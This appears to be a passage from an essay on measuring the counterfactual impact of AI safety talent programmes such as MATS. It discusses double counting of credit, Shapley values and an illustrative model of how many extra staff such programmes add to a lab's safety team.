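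Someone who thinks that companies would have hired large safety teams anyway, for commercial reasons, should be more worried about the founding of the labs, because the movement then added little safety research to make up for the lost time. But the same person may also think that Google or another company would have built similar models just as soon, in which case little time was lost.

A funder deciding on its next grant can no longer affect the founding of the labs. According to one of the two replies, so much money now goes into AI for other reasons that talent programmes can speed it up much less than they once might have. This is probably true of graduates who take ordinary jobs, but it is less reassuring about those who start companies. MATS says that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. Most of these start-ups are unlikely to train a frontier model, but Anthropic's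 founders also left their jobs to start a company that would put safety first. A funder should therefore track what alumni's companies do after raising money, as well as where other alumni work.

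## Dividing the credit and combining the steps

Suppose Hanna would have gone into finance if her university had had no EA group or if MATS had turned her down. Removing either one would leave the field with one fewer researcher, so each has a counterfactual effect of 1. If both put that figure in their annual reports, a funder who adds them up will count two researchers instead of one.

If a safety researcher went through both a student group and MATS, but either would have been enough to bring her into the field, each has a counterfactual effect of 0. Without the group, she would have found MATS by herself, and without MATS, her friends in the group would have steered her there. Adding the two effects gives the programmes no credit for recruiting her, even though she would be in finance if neither had existed.

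Careers that include several programmes are common. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes Adam, who joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety group, met a researcher at one of its retreats, applied to MATS, did the fellowship at Redwood Research and has worked there since. In the dataset of 647 profiles, 21.5% of fellows had done more than one fellowship.

Joey warned in *Triple counting impact in EA* (2018) that if five organisations were all needed for some result and each took full credit, the movement would claim 500% of it. In Joey's clearest example, four charities each spend $500 persuading the same donor, who then gives $1,000. Each charity reports raising $2 for every $1 it spent, but together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

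Someone from 80,000 Hours replied that such cases are fairly rare. The charity seldom claims more than 30% of the credit for a career change, and it usually assumes that the person would have made the same change six months to four years later anyway. Modest claims make double counting less likely, but if four organisations each claim 30% of the credit for Hanna's career change, their claims still add up to 120%.

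*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* defends the full claims and says the mistake is adding them. The student group's figure compares the real world with one that has MATS but no group, while MATS's figure compares it with one that has the group but no MATS. Their joint effect is the difference between the real world and one with neither, which has one fewer researcher whether both were necessary or either was enough. Comparing the real world with one that has none of the talent programmes therefore measures their combined effect without double counting, but it doesn't show how they should share the credit.

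### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing a joint result in 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explains it by imagining that the parties arrive in a random order, with every order equally likely. Each party gets credit for whatever it adds to what the earlier arrivals could have achieved, averaged over all the orders. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, gives the formula, which in words is:

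- Shapley value of a party = the sum, over every set of parties that includes it, of [(*k* − 1)! × (*n* − *k*)! ÷ *n*!] × (what the set achieves − what the set would achieve without that party)

Here *n* is the total number of parties and *k* is the number in the set. The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every smaller whole number down to 1, so 3! is 6. By convention, 0! is 1. The part in square brackets is the proportion of orders in which the party arrives just after the other members of the set.

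With only the student group and MATS, there are two possible orders:

| Order of arrival | Group adds, if both were necessary | Group adds, if either was enough |
|---|---:|---:|
| Group, then MATS | 0 | 1 |
| MATS, then group | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

MATS also gets one half in each case, so the shares add up to one Hanna.

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, parties that contribute equally must get equal shares, a party that never adds anything must get nothing, and a party's share of two results combined must equal the sum of its shares in each. Serrano thinks the last condition is more about simplifying the calculation than about fairness, but H. P. Young later derived the same rule without it.

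Hanna also needed a lab to hire her. If the student group, MATS and the lab were all necessary, each has a counterfactual effect of one researcher, so their claims add up to three. The Shapley value gives each a third of the credit. If the lab was necessary but either programme would have been enough, the lab gets two-thirds and each programme gets a sixth. The lab adds a researcher unless it joins first, which happens in a third of the possible orders of joining. Shapley got the same numbers for three traders, one with a left glove and two with a right glove each, where only a pair has value and the owner of the left glove gets two-thirds of it.

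In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) applies the rule to hiring. If an employer has one post and three equally good applicants with nothing else to do, the employer gets 75% of the credit and each applicant about 8%. No applicant has any counterfactual effect, because another could have done the job. Sempere infers that much of the credit for a job belongs to whoever created it. By that reasoning, the people who persuaded the labs to set up safety teams could deserve more credit than the programmes that filled the posts.

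The rule also divides blame. In another of Sempere's examples, ten people each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, and the first release does all the damage. None of them made any difference, given the other nine, but each gets a tenth of the blame. A MATS graduate on a lab's pretraining team is in much the same position if the lab could have replaced them the next day.

Shapley shares also depend on who counts as a party. If Hanna and Coefficient Giving were necessary too, MATS's share would fall from a third to a fifth, although its work is the same. Counting the student group and MATS as one party, because the same funder supports both, cuts their combined share from two-thirds to a half. If either programme would have been enough, the same merger raises their combined share from a third to a half. There is no correct number of parties, so a published Shapley value means little without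 a list of the parties counted.

### Sharing credit and choosing grants

Sempere recommends Shapley values for making decisions as well as for sharing credit, and supports this with an example from Rohin Shah. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they could fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each could fund a separate project that does 10. If each counts the whole effect of the joint project, 15 looks better than 10, so they choose it and do 15 units of good instead of 20. If they count Shapley shares, the joint project is worth only 7.5 to each, so they choose the separate ones.

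But if Bob has already paid for his half of the joint project, Alice's $1,000 will do 15 units of good there and 10 elsewhere. Crediting her with a share of only 7.5 would then lead her to give elsewhere and do less good. Toby Ord, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, argued that Shapley values suit cases in which other people's decisions are still "live". Once Bob has paid, only Alice still has a decision to make, and both methods give her 15.

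*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* accepts Ord's point but argues that few decisions are really settled, because EA funders are now so large that other donors may react to what they do. MATS might likewise be wrong if it assumed that universities would keep training researchers whatever it did.

A reader of that post showed that using Shapley values can also lead too many people to join in. Suppose three teams could each spend 2 units on a 50% chance of developing a vaccine worth 8. The expected gain after costs is 2 if one or two teams try, but only 1 if all three do. With all three taking part, each team's Shapley value is a third of a unit, so if teams go ahead whenever that value is positive, all three will. Another reader replied that the teams should compare that third of a unit with what else they could do with the money. That would help, though less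 than talking to one another. Three fellowships training people for the same few vacancies could make the same mistake.

Dividing credit can also make worthwhile actions look pointless. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* gives the example of an election in which the better candidate would do $10 billion more good. A voter with a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result can expect to do $10,000 of good. If she first divides the $10 billion among ten million people who voted the same way, and then multiplies her share by her chance of deciding the result, her vote seems to be worth a tenth of a cent. Commenters pointed out that she should use either her share of the credit or her chance of changing the result, because using both discounts her vote twice.

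Assessing each programme separately can also mislead a funder that supports several of them. A commenter on Joey's post gave the example of two charities, one that spends $6 on research and another that spends $6 publicising it. Together they raise $10 that neither could raise alone. If the research will happen anyway, a funder can raise the $10 by spending $6 on publicity, but a funder that pays for both spends $12 to raise the same amount. Coefficient Giving supports both university groups and MATS, so it needs to compare the total cost of Hanna's path with what the whole path achieved.

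The measures answer different questions:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| What would the field lose if MATS alone closed? | MATS's own counterfactual effect |
| What would it lose if every talent programme closed? | The programmes' joint counterfactual effect |
| How should the programmes and the lab share credit for what they did together? | Shapley value |

Most grants don't decide whether a programme exists, so a funder usually needs to know what the next million dollars would change. If 100 organisations campaign for a law and any 50 would have been enough, each can fairly take a hundredth of the credit, but money for a 101st would achieve nothing.

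Organisations that only want to avoid claiming the same result twice can agree on a simpler rule. In its guidance for 2025, Giving What We Can assigns $10,000 of value per new pledge to the work that brings the pledge about, and it may share that amount with partners. It assigns $5,000 to its own later work with the person who pledged. MATS and 80,000 Hours could agree on something similar for careers. The split would be arbitrary, but readers could add the two organisations' results together.

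### An invented team of 100

The question of how different a lab's safety team would be without the programmes calls for their joint effect. If the team would have existed anyway, the earlier steps combine into one formula:

- extra staff-equivalents = *N* × *s* × *p* × [*v* + (1 − *v*) × *g*]

*N* is the number of people on the team, and *s* is the share with a programme tie. *p* is the chance that someone with a tie would otherwise be somewhere else. In that case, *v* is the chance that their job would have stayed empty, and *g* is the share of their work that the next candidate would not have done. The square brackets contain the earlier replaceability rule, which used *p* for what is *v* here. One staff-equivalent is the work of an average team member.

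All the inputs below are illustrative, for a team of 100:

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Evidence behind it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| *s*, share with a tie | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | No census of any of the three labs |
| *p*, would be elsewhere | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Mostly people's own accounts |
| *v*, job stays empty | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Remarks by employers, and economic theory |
| *g*, gap to the next candidate | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | One small survey of EA leaders |
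| **Extra staff-equivalents** | **0.6** | **6.6** | **34** | |

In the middle case, 50 of the 100 staff have been through a programme, and 15 of those 50 would be working elsewhere without it. Of the jobs those 15 hold, 4.5 would be empty. Other people would fill the remaining 10.5 but do 20% less work, a loss equivalent to another 2.1 staff. The programmes have therefore added 6.6 staff-equivalents to the team of 100.

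The high result is about 60 times the low one, although none of the inputs differs by more than a factor of seven. This is because the formula multiplies them together. It is unlikely that all four are low or all four are high, so 0.6 and 34 are better read as extremes than as a likely range. Changing one input at a time shows which matter most:

| Input changed | Result with its low value | Result with its high value |
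|---|---:|---:|
| *s* | 4.0 | 9.2 |
| *p* | 2.2 | 13.2 |
| *v* | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| *g* | 5.6 | 8.7 |

The most influential input is *p*, and the evidence for it is weak. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Those that discussed what would otherwise have happened had only asked their participants. She also found that none had published anything on whether employers could have hired someone equally good, which is what *v* and *g* measure. She suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if this candidate had not applied.

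Estimates of *v* and *g* also have to assume that none of the programmes exists. Hiring managers today can often replace one programme graduate with another, so their answers would tend to understate the programmes' joint effect.

### A chance that there would be no team

The estimate of 6.6 staff-equivalents applies if the lab would have had a safety team of 100 anyway. If there is instead a 20% chance that it would have had none, the expected effect is 20% of 100 plus 80% of 6.6, or about 25 staff-equivalents. Even the low inputs give about 20, so most of the estimate now comes from the guessed 20% chance.

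A 7% chance that the team would not have existed without the programmes adds about as much to the estimate as all the other steps combined, and nobody has a good way to tell 7% from 2% or 20%. The estimate of 25 staff-equivalents is also an average of two very different possibilities. The programmes added 6.6 staff-equivalents if the team would have existed anyway, and all 100 if it would not.

The 20% chance of no team must also be based on the same imagined world as the other inputs. Someone who sets *p* by imagining a world without talent programmes, but sets the chance of no team by imagining a world without EA, will credit the programmes with what donors such as Jaan Tallinn did. If only the programmes were missing, the chance of no team could be close to zero at a lab such as Google DeepMind.

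One can still use the Shapley rule to divide these totals between the programmes and the lab. The lab alone would have had the equivalent of 93.4 staff, and the programmes without a lab would have had none. The programmes' Shapley value is therefore half of the 6.6 staff they add, or 3.3, and the lab gets the other 96.7. Including the 20% chance of no team raises the programmes' share to about 12.6. The 6.6 and the 25 remain the estimates of what the team would lose without the programmes.

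### What the formula leaves out

The programmes get no credit under the formula for the 35 people with a tie who would have joined the team anyway. Kidd, replying to Thomas-Walters, said that the main aim of MATS is to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. If those 35 people each arrived a year early because of the programmes, and the lab could otherwise have filled their jobs on the same terms as before, the programmes added about 15 researcher-years, which is more than two years' work for the 6.6 extra staff-equivalents. If the programmes also made them 10% better at their jobs, that would add another 3.5 staff-equivalents.

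Other commenters pointed out that a fellowship saves employers the work of finding and testing candidates, and that fellows sometimes start organisations together. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research, which he founded to test AI models for deception, would not exist without MATS. A count of a lab's safety team would not include Apollo's staff, or a runner-up like Tom if he went to a nonprofit.

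The formula also leaves out graduates who went into capabilities work. If MATS's ratio of eight safety jobs to one in capabilities held for this lab, the lab would have about six capabilities staff with ties to the programmes, alongside the 50 in safety. With the same middle inputs, the programmes would have added 0.8 of a capabilities researcher as well as the 6.6 safety researchers.

Averages can mislead even within the safety team if some people do much more work than others. One commenter with experience of selecting people for AI safety training said the best three participants out of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Suppose that the ten strongest of the 50 people with ties do as much work as the other 40, and that *p* still averages 0.3. Thomas-Walters argues that the most impressive applicants are the likeliest to find their own way in. If so, *p* might be 0.1 for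 the top ten and 0.35 for the rest, and the programmes' effect would fall from 6.6 to about 5. If the top ten instead had the best offers from other industries, *p* might be 0.7 for them and 0.2 for the rest, and the effect would be about 10.
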